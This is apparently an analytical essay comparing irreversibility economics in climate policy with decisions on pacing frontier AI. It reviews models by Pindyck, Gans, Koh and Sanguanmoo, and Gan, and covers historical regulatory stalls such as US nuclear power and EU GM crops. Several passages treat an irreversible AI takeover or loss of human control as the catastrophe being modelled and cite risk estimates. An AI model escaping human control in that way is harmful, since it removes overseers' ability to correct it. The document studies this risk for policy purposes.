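In 2000 Fisher argued that economic models mostly neglected the danger of an irreversible catastrophe. His example was the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would raise sea levels by five to six meters. More greenhouse gas in the atmosphere probably makes such an event more likely, so cutting emissions reduces the chance of disaster as well as the ordinary damage. Fisher and Narain found that this raises the best level of early investment, regardless of how much of the equipment's cost is sunk. In theory, it also means that sunk costs no longer clearly favor waiting, because avoiding waste has to be weighed against preventing disaster. In their simulation, however, sunk capital still had the larger effect.

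This depends on people being able to affect the risk. In 1998 Narain and Fisher noted that if a catastrophe is equally likely whatever anyone does, a higher chance of it can be a reason to emit more, since there is less point in saving for a future that may never come. Pindyck (1998) objected in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that the kind of catastrophe in their model has a very limited effect because it acts like a higher discount rate. A threshold that left people alive but much worse off might affect the timing of policy quite differently.

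The models so far treat spending on pollution control as sunk, but not spending on polluting plants. Yet a country that waits may go on building coal plants, which are also hard to convert to other uses. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2018) adds this second irreversibility to a version of DICE. It finds that if owners cannot convert polluting plants, society should stop building them earlier than it otherwise would, so that fewer have to stand idle later. Investment should stop even while existing plants earn more than other assets, because a new plant's early profits would not make up for its later losses. The paper cites an estimate of almost $1 trillion in planned investment in fossil fuel power plants.

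This effect appeared only when the climate target was strict, such as keeping warming below 2°C. Investors in the model also know future policy, so the model doesn't measure the value of waiting for information. But it does show that waiting also has sunk costs, which Pindyck's comparison leaves out.

*Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) criticizes earlier studies for effectively taking only one irreversibility into account. In Pindyck's model, lasting pollution adds to the damage but creates no option value, and in Kolstad's simulations, the limit on emissions never applies. In the paper's own model, both irreversibilities affect the decision, and the result depends on the cost of reducing pollution later. If that cost is low, society can pollute more now. If it is high, the option of cleaning up is worth little, so society should avoid building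 up the pollution.

The two effects cancel out when the cost is around $10 a ton. Pommeret and Prieur used $27.28, a carbon price taken from DICE, and concluded that people who ignore irreversibility may pollute too much. They admit that the result would probably be weaker if society could adopt a policy more than once. In their model, greater uncertainty lowers the best level of pollution before the policy but also delays the policy. So a government may have reason to be more careful with emissions now and still delay the expensive program.

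More recently, economists have approached the problem by asking what price to put on carbon. *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018) models a society that learns how much damage warming does by living through it. The carbon price should grow faster than the economy until there has been enough warming to reveal the true long-run damage, and more slowly than the economy once that information starts to arrive. In Pindyck's two-period model, the information arrives in year ten whatever society does. Waiting for it is much less attractive if it comes only from letting the planet warm. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019) adapted a model for pricing financial assets to set a carbon price when future damage is uncertain. Neither the 2018 model nor the 2019 model was built to compare sunk spending on pollution control with long-lasting gases, so neither can show which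 has the stronger effect.

The economists agree more about the direction of each effect than about its size. Unrecoverable spending is usually a reason to wait, while irreparable damage is a reason to act now if later action could not make up for it. Which reason is stronger depends on how long the damage lasts, how much of the cost is recoverable, how heavily the planner discounts the future, and whether useful news will arrive before a threshold is crossed. These facts cannot be derived mathematically, and Fisher warned that the policy implications are "quite sensitive to the way we model that reality".

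Fisher and Narain advised planners who have several ways to cut emissions to prefer those that leave equipment people can put to other uses. Planners can follow this advice without knowing which force is stronger.

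## Does the climate reasoning carry over to AI?

The climate reasoning carries over to AI in outline, because both regulating and waiting bring lasting losses and governments will know more later. In principle, someone could apply Pindyck's formula to the cost of an AI rule, the share of that cost a later government could recover, and the harm that builds up in the meantime. But AI differs from a warming climate in several ways, some of which affect whether regulating or waiting is better.

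### How AI differs from a warming climate

Climate policy sinks money mainly into equipment. That is a smaller worry with AI, because chips are easy to put to other uses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, notes that if a rule limited development, companies could use the spare chips to serve paying customers. The lasting loss from an AI rule is mostly progress, along with the effort of creating an agency and complying with its requirements. Some of that effort keeps its value, since people who can test AI systems are useful under almost any policy.

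AI also changes much faster than the climate. Fisher and Narain's simulation used ten-year periods. In the AI Futures Project's main example, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outdoing top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Shorter periods can strengthen the case for waiting. If the news in Pindyck's two-period example arrived after one year instead of ten, waiting would beat acting now by about $341 million instead of $87 million, because little pollution builds up in a year. Expecting news soon is a good reason to keep options open, provided the news comes before the damage.

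Scientists can learn a lot about the climate without burning more coal. With AI, some dangers show up in laboratory tests, but others appear only when many people use a system, so restricting its use may also limit the evidence about those dangers.

An AI catastrophe could also end people's ability to learn from mistakes. People could still respond to a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, but nobody could use the lesson if AI systems permanently escaped human control. The AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate risks in advance, because evaluating them afterward doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable.

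Finally, the climate models have a single planner, while a country that restrains its AI developers has rivals who may catch up in the meantime. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that overly strict rules could also drive development to places with less oversight. The country would then lose ground to its rivals without becoming safer. The AI Futures Project gives a reason to think the loss would be smaller than it looks. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal, so they would slow down too.

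### Learning by waiting

Economists who model AI policy have focused mostly on how society learns. People may learn about a technology's effects as time passes, without expanding its use (learning by waiting). In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns only this way and find a case for slow adoption.

In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the danger comes to light at a random date that doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. From then on, the technology does damage wherever it is used, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old one.

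Every year without bad news makes a disaster less likely. In the paper's example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

Write N and O for what a sector would produce this year with the new and the old technology, and G and g for the growth rates of the two technologies. Let H be the yearly damage after a disaster, r the discount rate, p the present chance that a disaster is coming, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and s the chance that the sector could not switch back. The sector should adopt the new technology when

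N − O > pλs × [O ÷ (r − g) + (H − N) ÷ (r − G)].

The left side is this year's gain from adopting. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the old technology's output that the sector would give up plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is between one and five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology would get stuck. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the formula implies that the first sectors should adopt it after about 18 years and the last after about 40. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should start after about nine years but take almost 60 to finish.

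If a technology could do severe damage, faster growth in its capabilities is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The damage grows with those capabilities, so faster growth makes it worse to be unable to abandon the technology. Faster growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

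Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The government can correct this with a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. If it cannot set a separate tax for each sector, a temporary ban on the technology in the most dangerous sectors can still help.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that society can learn by waiting, since people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for hacking, where testers can see what a model can do before criminals get it. It fits less well with their own example of irreversible use, in which schools may be unable to remove chatbots once it becomes clear that they harm students' learning. Nobody could discover that harm unless some students used chatbots. Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their conclusion that early adoption might teach society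 something, and that trying the technology in a few sectors could make sense.

### Learning by doing

People can also find out about a technology's effects by building or using more of it, which is called learning by doing. The economist Joshua Gans assumes this kind of learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) and finds a case for faster adoption.

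In this model, a planner decides how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the planner's chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption as a share of full adoption. The chance is 50% at half of full adoption and 100% at full adoption.

In an invented example, full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and also does damage of 2 if AI is harmful. The planner thinks there is a 52% chance that AI is harmful, and gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. The expected damage, 1.04, is greater than the benefit, so a planner who could learn nothing would not use AI at all. If adoption is reversible, a planner who can learn should adopt it fully. The expected net loss in the first period is 0.04, but the 48% chance that AI proves safe and brings a benefit in the second period is worth 0.43 today. If AI proves harmful, the planner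 stops using it.

If adoption is irreversible, the same planner should start at about 46% of full adoption and expand if no harm appears. A more optimistic planner, who puts the chance of harm at 40%, would adopt AI fully if there were nothing to learn, but should start at about 78% if learning is possible.

Gans compares these results with what he calls "lab learning", his version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best level of adoption in the first period. A planner is optimistic if the expected benefit of AI is greater than the expected damage.

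| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| By waiting | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, goes too far when it concludes that there is "no reason to delay" if harms can be assessed only through real-world use. In Gans's own model, an optimist who cannot reverse adoption has a reason to adopt more slowly.

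The case for faster adoption also assumes that the planner can still respond after the harm occurs. Gans is concerned mainly with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which resemble the harms people feared from earlier information technology. A government can see such harms and react to them. If the harm were a permanent loss of control, no one might be able to respond after the first period of full adoption.

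The two kinds of learning suit different dangers. Gans notes that laboratory testing works well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when people change their behavior in response to the product. A new social media algorithm, for example, may seem harmless at first but have broader effects once everyone uses it. A government could therefore sensibly hold back a model that might help someone build a weapon, because testers can examine that risk, while letting schools try a tutoring program. The limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues propose would also produce some evidence from use.

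Learning about harm helps little if there is nothing safer to switch to. Gans therefore suggests that governments fund AI designs that the market neglects. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor and the industry stayed with it, although other designs might have been safer and more efficient.

### A speed limit that adjusts to evidence

Most AI policies involve both kinds of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns both as time passes and as it scales up a technology that nobody can scale back. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It also takes more risk than society would like, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes some of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

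Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The firm can do as it likes below the cap. The regulator finds the right cap by working out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. For instance, it might allow a doubling in scale this year, and another next year only if tests find nothing alarming.

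The proof compares the speed limit with direct control by the regulator. No policy can guarantee a better result than direct control, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no policy beats letting the regulator choose. The speed limit guarantees a result at least as good as direct control. If the firm goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops short, it has either seen bad news or wants to be able to stop if bad news arrives. Society has more to lose than the firm, or less to gain, so caution that is worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for society.

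This reasoning would fail for a firm that held back a good technology for reasons of its own, such as a lack of money, but the model excludes that case.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show why a regulator would keep to the speed limit even if no law required it. At every date, the cap is what the regulator considers best given the evidence so far, so it has no reason to abandon it. Other policies, such as a schedule of fees and rebates, can offer the same guarantee at the outset, but the regulator would later do better by changing them. A firm that expects this may change its behavior to influence the next version of the policy. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would never want to change.

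If a government has to bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did, the permanent downsides of regulating increase. An adaptive speed limit doesn't require this, at least while the regulator's aims stay the same. But a new government with other priorities, or a regulator under pressure from lobbyists, might still drop the limit.

A slower pace can also give society time to reduce the danger through safety research or better institutions, and Koh and Sanguanmoo report that their results still hold when they include this effect. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026 they judged that the 2023 call to pause the largest AI experiments looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. That is a fair point about learning by doing, but experience with those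 systems is weak evidence about dangers that appear only at higher levels of capability.

### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

In all these AI models, the government can change its rules at no cost and no rival takes advantage of a delay. They therefore leave out much of the lasting cost of restraint. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes part of it by limiting how long the delay can be. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.)

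Gan studies pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, and asks whether a government can keep two promises at once. The first is to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is to delay no advance in capability past a deadline, which represents the country's lead over a rival.

In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI systems more capable and doing safety research. Running the current system is dangerous for as long as it continues. Moving to a stronger system adds a further danger, which doesn't depend on how quickly the company moves. Slowing down therefore tends to increase the total risk unless the company uses the extra time well for safety research.

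In Gan's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, and the ceiling on risk is a little under 5% a month. Without any safety research, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, it would need 17.2 months to reduce the danger that much. It has 30 months in all, so the government can keep to both the deadline and the ceiling only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

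The real requirement is higher, because the company also has to develop its models. Gan describes a schedule that would work. For a year, the company stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original full-speed schedule, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

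This schedule meets both commitments if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, a different schedule reduces that loss to 4.1%, and the chance of catastrophe is still at most 8%.

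Customers would get no services for 30 months, and the five-year loss is only 13% because services grow so fast afterward. When Gan assumes that full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the loss rises to 43%. The model also assumes that computing power doubles every six months regardless of the rules, although a company with no paying customers might struggle to buy the chips.

The results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it is half as productive as assumed, and the company slows down only as much as the ceiling requires, the delay grows from 12 months to 25. The chance of catastrophe is then 6.6 percentage points higher than at full speed, because there are more months of danger, even though each is less dangerous. This comparison adjusts the dangers so that the full-speed risk stays at 75%. If Gan leaves the dangers as they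 were, the full-speed risk is 93.5% and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1%, but with a delay of almost 33 months. The results also depend on whether safety methods keep working on stronger models. If half of the knowledge loses its value along the way, the year-long safety schedule needs safety research to be slightly more productive than the scenario assumes.

The scenario's main inputs are the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project. It offered the 75% risk and the 18 months "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from another of the group's guesses, that good regulation could reduce the risk to around 40%.

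Gan cites much lower estimates of the danger from other people. A forecasting group put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk doesn't change how productive safety research must be, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. But customers would give up the same services to avoid a much smaller danger. The scenario is more useful for showing how these quantities affect each other than for estimating any of them.

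### Which quantities decide the answer?

Whether a government should restrain AI now or wait depends mainly on five quantities:

- How recoverable a rule is. The more a country can get back after lifting a rule, including the progress it gave up, the less it risks by acting early.
- How long a capability lead lasts. In Gan's scenario, cutting the permitted delay from 12 months to six raises the minimum productivity of safety research from 57% to 72% of the assumed level.
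- How recoverable deployment is. If organizations can stop using a system when bad news arrives, wide use is a reasonable way to learn about it.
- How fast each course yields evidence. A delay teaches little if nobody studies the systems in the meantime, and wide use teaches little if nobody monitors it.
- How large the worst losses are on each side. Evidence is worth nothing after a loss that leaves nobody able to act on it.

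## Has regulation ever stalled a technology for good?

Restrictions have held back several technologies for decades, though high costs, weak demand or accidents usually contributed. Other restrictions ended within a few years. This history is relevant to how much lost progress a country could recover after lifting an AI rule. The table compares five well-known cases.

| Case | What was restricted | How long | What was lost | What reversal has taken |
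|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Building reactors, through stricter licensing and safety rules | Since about 1970 | Fast construction, experienced builders | A 2025 executive order and a series of new rules |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops in the EU | Growing and selling them without EU approval | Since the 1990s | Almost all commercial growing | A 2025 deal to exempt many gene-edited plants, but not older kinds of GM crop |
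| GM crops in Switzerland | All commercial growing | Since 2005, now until the end of 2030 | Farmers' option to grow them | Nothing yet, though parliament could let the ban expire |
| US supersonic flight | Civil flights over land faster than sound | Since 1973 | Domestic routes | A 2025 executive order and a proposed repeal |
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments that combine genes from different organisms | From 1974, mostly eased by the early 1980s | A few years of some research | Changes to a funding agency's guidelines |

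### Why did the United States stop building reactors?

By 1990 the United States had put more than 100 commercial reactors into service, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Only three have started up this century. Federal law never banned new reactors, so the dispute is about how much regulation contributed to making them too slow and expensive to build.

Licensing for nuclear plants became slower. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, measured the delays from archival records. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, had to prepare its own environmental impact statement for each plant. Construction permit reviews averaged 14 months before the ruling, 40 months for applications already under review at the time, and 33 months for later ones. But reviews had been getting longer since the late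 1960s, so the ruling cannot explain the whole increase.

Opposition to nuclear power was more than obstruction. According to Benson, a 1979 study by Cohen found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections at permit hearings. Cases with objections about accidents still took about 11 months longer, and Cohen concluded that the regulator's own doubts about reactor safety were the main cause of delay. The extra time may have improved safety. Benson found that reactors with a 1% longer operating license review had 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents a month, after allowing for differences in age, design and other conditions. These incidents were minor, and Benson doesn't claim that longer reviews caused the reduction.

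Separating regulation from other causes of rising costs is harder. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) divides the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 items and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. According to the government database behind these figures, indirect costs rose partly because of new safety rules, along with constant redesign, repeated work and low morale. The split between direct and indirect costs therefore doesn't show how much of the increase regulation caused.

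Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction, and another 30% to research and development, which included a redesign with much thicker steel. Most of the rest came from workers getting less done for reasons that regulation did not directly cause. The first 30% probably understates the effect of regulation, because safety was one aim of the redesign. It also covers only the building's direct construction costs, which were 3% to 4% of the cost of a whole plant in 1976 and 1987.

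*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of three case studies by the research group AI Impacts, puts the effect far higher, stating that safety oversight increased American construction costs tenfold. Eash-Gates and colleagues found large increases from other causes, so their results don't support that claim.

Accidents complicate the question further. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares 91 American reactors with 66 French ones. American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. Costs rose sharply for plants under construction in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In the second part of the report, Pielke cites a 2016 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the median cost of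 these plants was 2.8 times that of earlier ones. He attributes the difference to physical rework after regulators ordered design changes to half-built plants. The effects of the accident and the regulation are almost impossible to separate here, since the accident was the reason for the orders.

French costs rose more modestly, which suggests that a country could keep building after Three Mile Island. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of American rules, because French builders also saved money by having the same firm build the same model repeatedly. The sides in the debate over regulation are also unusual. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* complains that many supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation raised costs much, while opponents of nuclear power say that it did.

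Utilities also had less need for new plants. American electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, but it grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. Benson lists lower demand forecasts, high interest rates and cost overruns among the reasons utilities abandoned reactors in the 1980s. None of these studies measures how many reactors utilities would have canceled for lack of demand alone.

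Official halts were a small part of nuclear power's stall. Licensing stopped for 18 months after the 1971 ruling and for less than a year after Three Mile Island. The lasting damage came from higher costs and from uncertainty about what regulators would require next.

The losses may have been large. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that the worldwide slowdown in building reactors after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution, 141 million of them in the United States. They warn against taking the global number literally, and could not estimate how much harm the slowdown prevented by averting accidents. The American figure seems especially doubtful because, according to Benson, nobody was proposing new plants there by the 1980s.

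American officials have recently rewritten many of the rules for nuclear power. In May 2025 an executive order required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to speed up licensing. In March 2026 the commission issued a new licensing framework, which it expects to reduce the time and cost of bringing new reactors into service. According to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, only two reactors had begun operating under the previous process in nearly 40 years. The commission has since proposed a wider overhaul of plant licensing.

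Two narrower changes followed. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants can now use test data from government demonstration reactors, although they must still meet the commission's requirements. In November the commission announced that its independent committee of safety experts would focus on novel designs and other important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

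The reform changed a good deal on paper in about 18 months, but it will take years of construction to find out whether plants become cheaper. Pielke points out that Congress has not written the planned limits on mid-construction design changes into law, so a later administration could revisit them. Investors therefore have to consider whether the reform will last.

### Bans that outlived their first purpose

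In 2005 Swiss voters approved a moratorium on GM farming that was due to end in November 2010. In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the government proposed the first extension to allow time for scientific work. It later wanted more time to write rules on protecting GM-free farming and on where GM crops could grow, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*.

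Parliament voted in June 2025 to keep the moratorium until the end of 2030, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. The lower house had approved the extension by 153 votes to 42. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that the house's committee first wanted the ban to end in 2027 but the government asked for longer, and that the aim was again to gain time.

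A five-year ban will thus have lasted a quarter of a century, even though it had an expiration date and its supporters had to win a vote for each extension. The loss is probably modest, because scientists can still run field trials and shops can sell GM food. The government has said it would draw up rules for growing GM crops if consumers became more accepting and farmers showed real interest. In 2024 it announced a separate law for newer breeding techniques, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*.

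The European Union never permanently banned genetically modified (GM) crops, but its farmers still grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. Member states stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s and resumed in 2004, but farmers did not start growing many of them. In 2015 the EU allowed each member state to prohibit cultivation, and more than half soon did so in all or part of their territory. The German chemical company BASF had already moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe.

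In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules. The exemption doesn't cover crops that contain genes from unrelated species. After more than 25 years, the agreement eases restrictions mainly for a newer technique and leaves those on the original technique largely in place.

The American ban on supersonic flight has lasted even longer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it in 1973 because of sonic booms, the loud bangs people on the ground hear when an aircraft flies faster than sound. The agency acknowledged then that the rule could change, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. But DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) notes that the agency didn't propose a general repeal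 until July 2, 2026, 53 years later.

The proposal would replace the ban with a limit on noise. The pressure of a boom at ground level could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot (Holland & Knight, 2026). The boom from Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, was more than 15 times as strong. Manufacturers say modern navigation equipment may let pilots choose speeds and altitudes at which the boom never reaches the ground. The FAA aims to finalize this rule and another on noise by mid-2027.

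The ban closed a large market to supersonic airlines, but Congress had already stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971. Concorde flew across the Atlantic, where the ban didn't apply, and still sold very poorly because it burned so much fuel and carried so few passengers. Without the ban, companies might have developed quieter aircraft sooner, or decided that too few people would pay for the speed.

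### Gene research after Asilomar

Recombinant DNA research recovered much faster. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, because bacteria carrying foreign genes might spread disease. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the likely danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them repeatedly as the feared dangers failed to appear. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

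The guidelines were easy to change because they were mostly conditions on research grants. NIH could amend them without a vote in Congress, where several bills to regulate the research had failed. The scientists who had called for restraint also wanted to get back to work, and they had kept their laboratories and staff in the meantime. New evidence therefore reached people who had the power to loosen the rules and a reason to do so.

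GM crops and engineered insulin depend on the same basic technique, yet Europe restricted the crops for decades while its patients used the insulin. The science alone can't explain the difference. Patients could see what they gained from insulin, while shoppers saw little benefit in crops that mainly helped farmers.

### How typical are the famous cases?

Counting only famous cases makes regulation look more permanent than it is. People remember nuclear power and GM crops because the restrictions on them lasted. Rules that a government drops after a few months attract little attention, as do industries such as aviation and medicine, which have kept advancing under strict regulation.

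The existing surveys don't remove this bias. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects technologies that people failed to pursue despite a large incentive. As of 2023, it listed only three that the group had investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. About a dozen others, including airships and fracking, were listed as plausible candidates. Since the group chose cases in which something had held the technology back, the list can't show how often regulation does so.

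The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has gathered a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further study. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, he argues that people probably underestimate how common restraint is, because they rarely hear of weapons that states planned but never built. For example, most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states considered or began ended without a bomb.

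Maas is right that histories of technology overlook what nobody built, but his list includes many causes besides regulation. France's hovertrain suffered from officials' conflicts of interest, and a Soviet committee canceled an early version of the internet. Neither Maas nor AI Impacts attempts a survey that could be used to estimate the odds for AI. Such a survey would start from all restrictions on new technologies, including the forgotten ones, and check whether each restricted technology recovered.

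### What makes a restriction last?

When an industry stops building, workers retire and suppliers turn to other products, and repealing a safety rule would not bring back the lost skills. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina, the first American nuclear projects begun in decades, crews placed concrete eight to 13 times more slowly than industry estimates assumed. Eash-Gates and colleagues mention gaps in skills and training as one possible cause.

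AI Impacts makes the broader claim that limiting the number of nuclear plants kept the industry from learning to build them cheaply. The American evidence for this is mixed. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined four standard reactor designs and found that each became more expensive as companies built more of it. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. More construction under the same conditions might not have reduced costs.

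Some groups also gain from a restriction and defend it. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, fossil fuel companies gave more money to members of the US Congress, and members who received more of it voted against nuclear power more often. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions also became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. These are correlations, but the British members were no more likely than others to raise other safety issues, which suggests that their opposition didn't come from a greater concern for safety in general.

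Legislative veto points, the stages at which someone can block a decision, can protect existing rules and also help opponents create new obstacles. Benson cites research that compared the United States with Japan and found that America's many veto points let states and local groups contest nuclear policy. Even without veto points, regulators may have little reason to relax a rule. AI Impacts notes that they take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well.

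Public fear can outlast the evidence that caused it. Opponents of nuclear power still cite disasters from decades ago, and many people took Chernobyl as proof that all reactors should close, although its design was very different from that of most Western reactors. Such fear also affects investors, because politicians may respond to it with new rules after the money is spent.

American utilities learned in the 1970s that rules could change after a reactor was licensed, when the Atomic Energy Commission applied new emergency cooling standards to existing licensees. More recently, the owners of the V.C. Summer nuclear project abandoned it after spending $9 billion. An investor who remembers these cases will want a higher return from the next plant, even if the rules have improved. Even a mistaken belief that a technology is restricted can hold it back. Maas reports that English investors neglected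 mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them.

### AI rules so far

By comparison, governments have quickly lifted, delayed or weakened several AI rules. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. As with the restraint on recombinant DNA, one body could lift the block, and OpenAI knew what it had to change. Four weeks was also too short for workers to lose skills or for competitors to depend on the block.

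The EU's AI Act is harder to change because it is legislation, but it too came under revision early. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, and the proposal would delay them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

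In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate AI, because people can amend rules as they learn more. But they say rules usually persist even when new evidence suggests a change, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. They also write that the Trump administration had apparently put significant pressure on the EU to loosen its rules.

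American states have changed course as well. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. New York's governor signed a frontier-model safety law in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's. President Trump has issued an executive order intended to override state AI laws.

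These examples show that governments can change AI rules before they are established, but not that an established rule would be easy to remove. Of these rules, only Italy's block had kept people from using a system, and only briefly. The European and state rules came up for revision before companies had to comply with the parts in question, so few firms had built their business around them. Companies that have not yet paid to comply have good reason to ask for a delay, but once they have paid, some may prefer to keep a rule that burdens new competitors. The AI Act already has other defenders in the civil society groups that lobbied for it, which objected to the revision.

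AI also differs from the technologies that stalled longest. AI Impacts doubts that limits on use would slow AI development as much as they slowed nuclear power, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems more capable without deploying them widely. Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a technology offered no profit until a long project was complete, or when a single institution controlled it. AI developers can sell each new model, and many companies compete. This makes a permanent stall less likely, but it also makes restraint harder to achieve.

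The design of an AI rule would partly determine how closely it resembled nuclear regulation. Very large computing facilities are expensive and take a long time to build, so if they required a license, a regulator could change the requirements halfway through construction. Investors who lost money as a result might remember it long after the government had repealed the license. A rule that required companies to test a finished model would put much less money at risk, and companies could stop testing as soon as the rule ended.

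## Can a lost lead in AI be regained?

Lifting an AI rule frees a country's developers, but it does not undo the gains rivals made while the rule was in force. Whether the country can catch up depends on whether it lost its lead in model quality, in the number of chips and data centers, or in how widely its economy uses AI. These leads erode at very different speeds, though debates about pausing AI often treat them as one. Followers have matched leading models within months, while a country that falls behind in making chips may need decades to recover, if it ever does.

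### How far behind are the followers?

Most measurements of AI leads concern models. Many compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which developers run on their own servers. The best open models are Chinese, so this comparison also gives a rough idea of the gap between countries.

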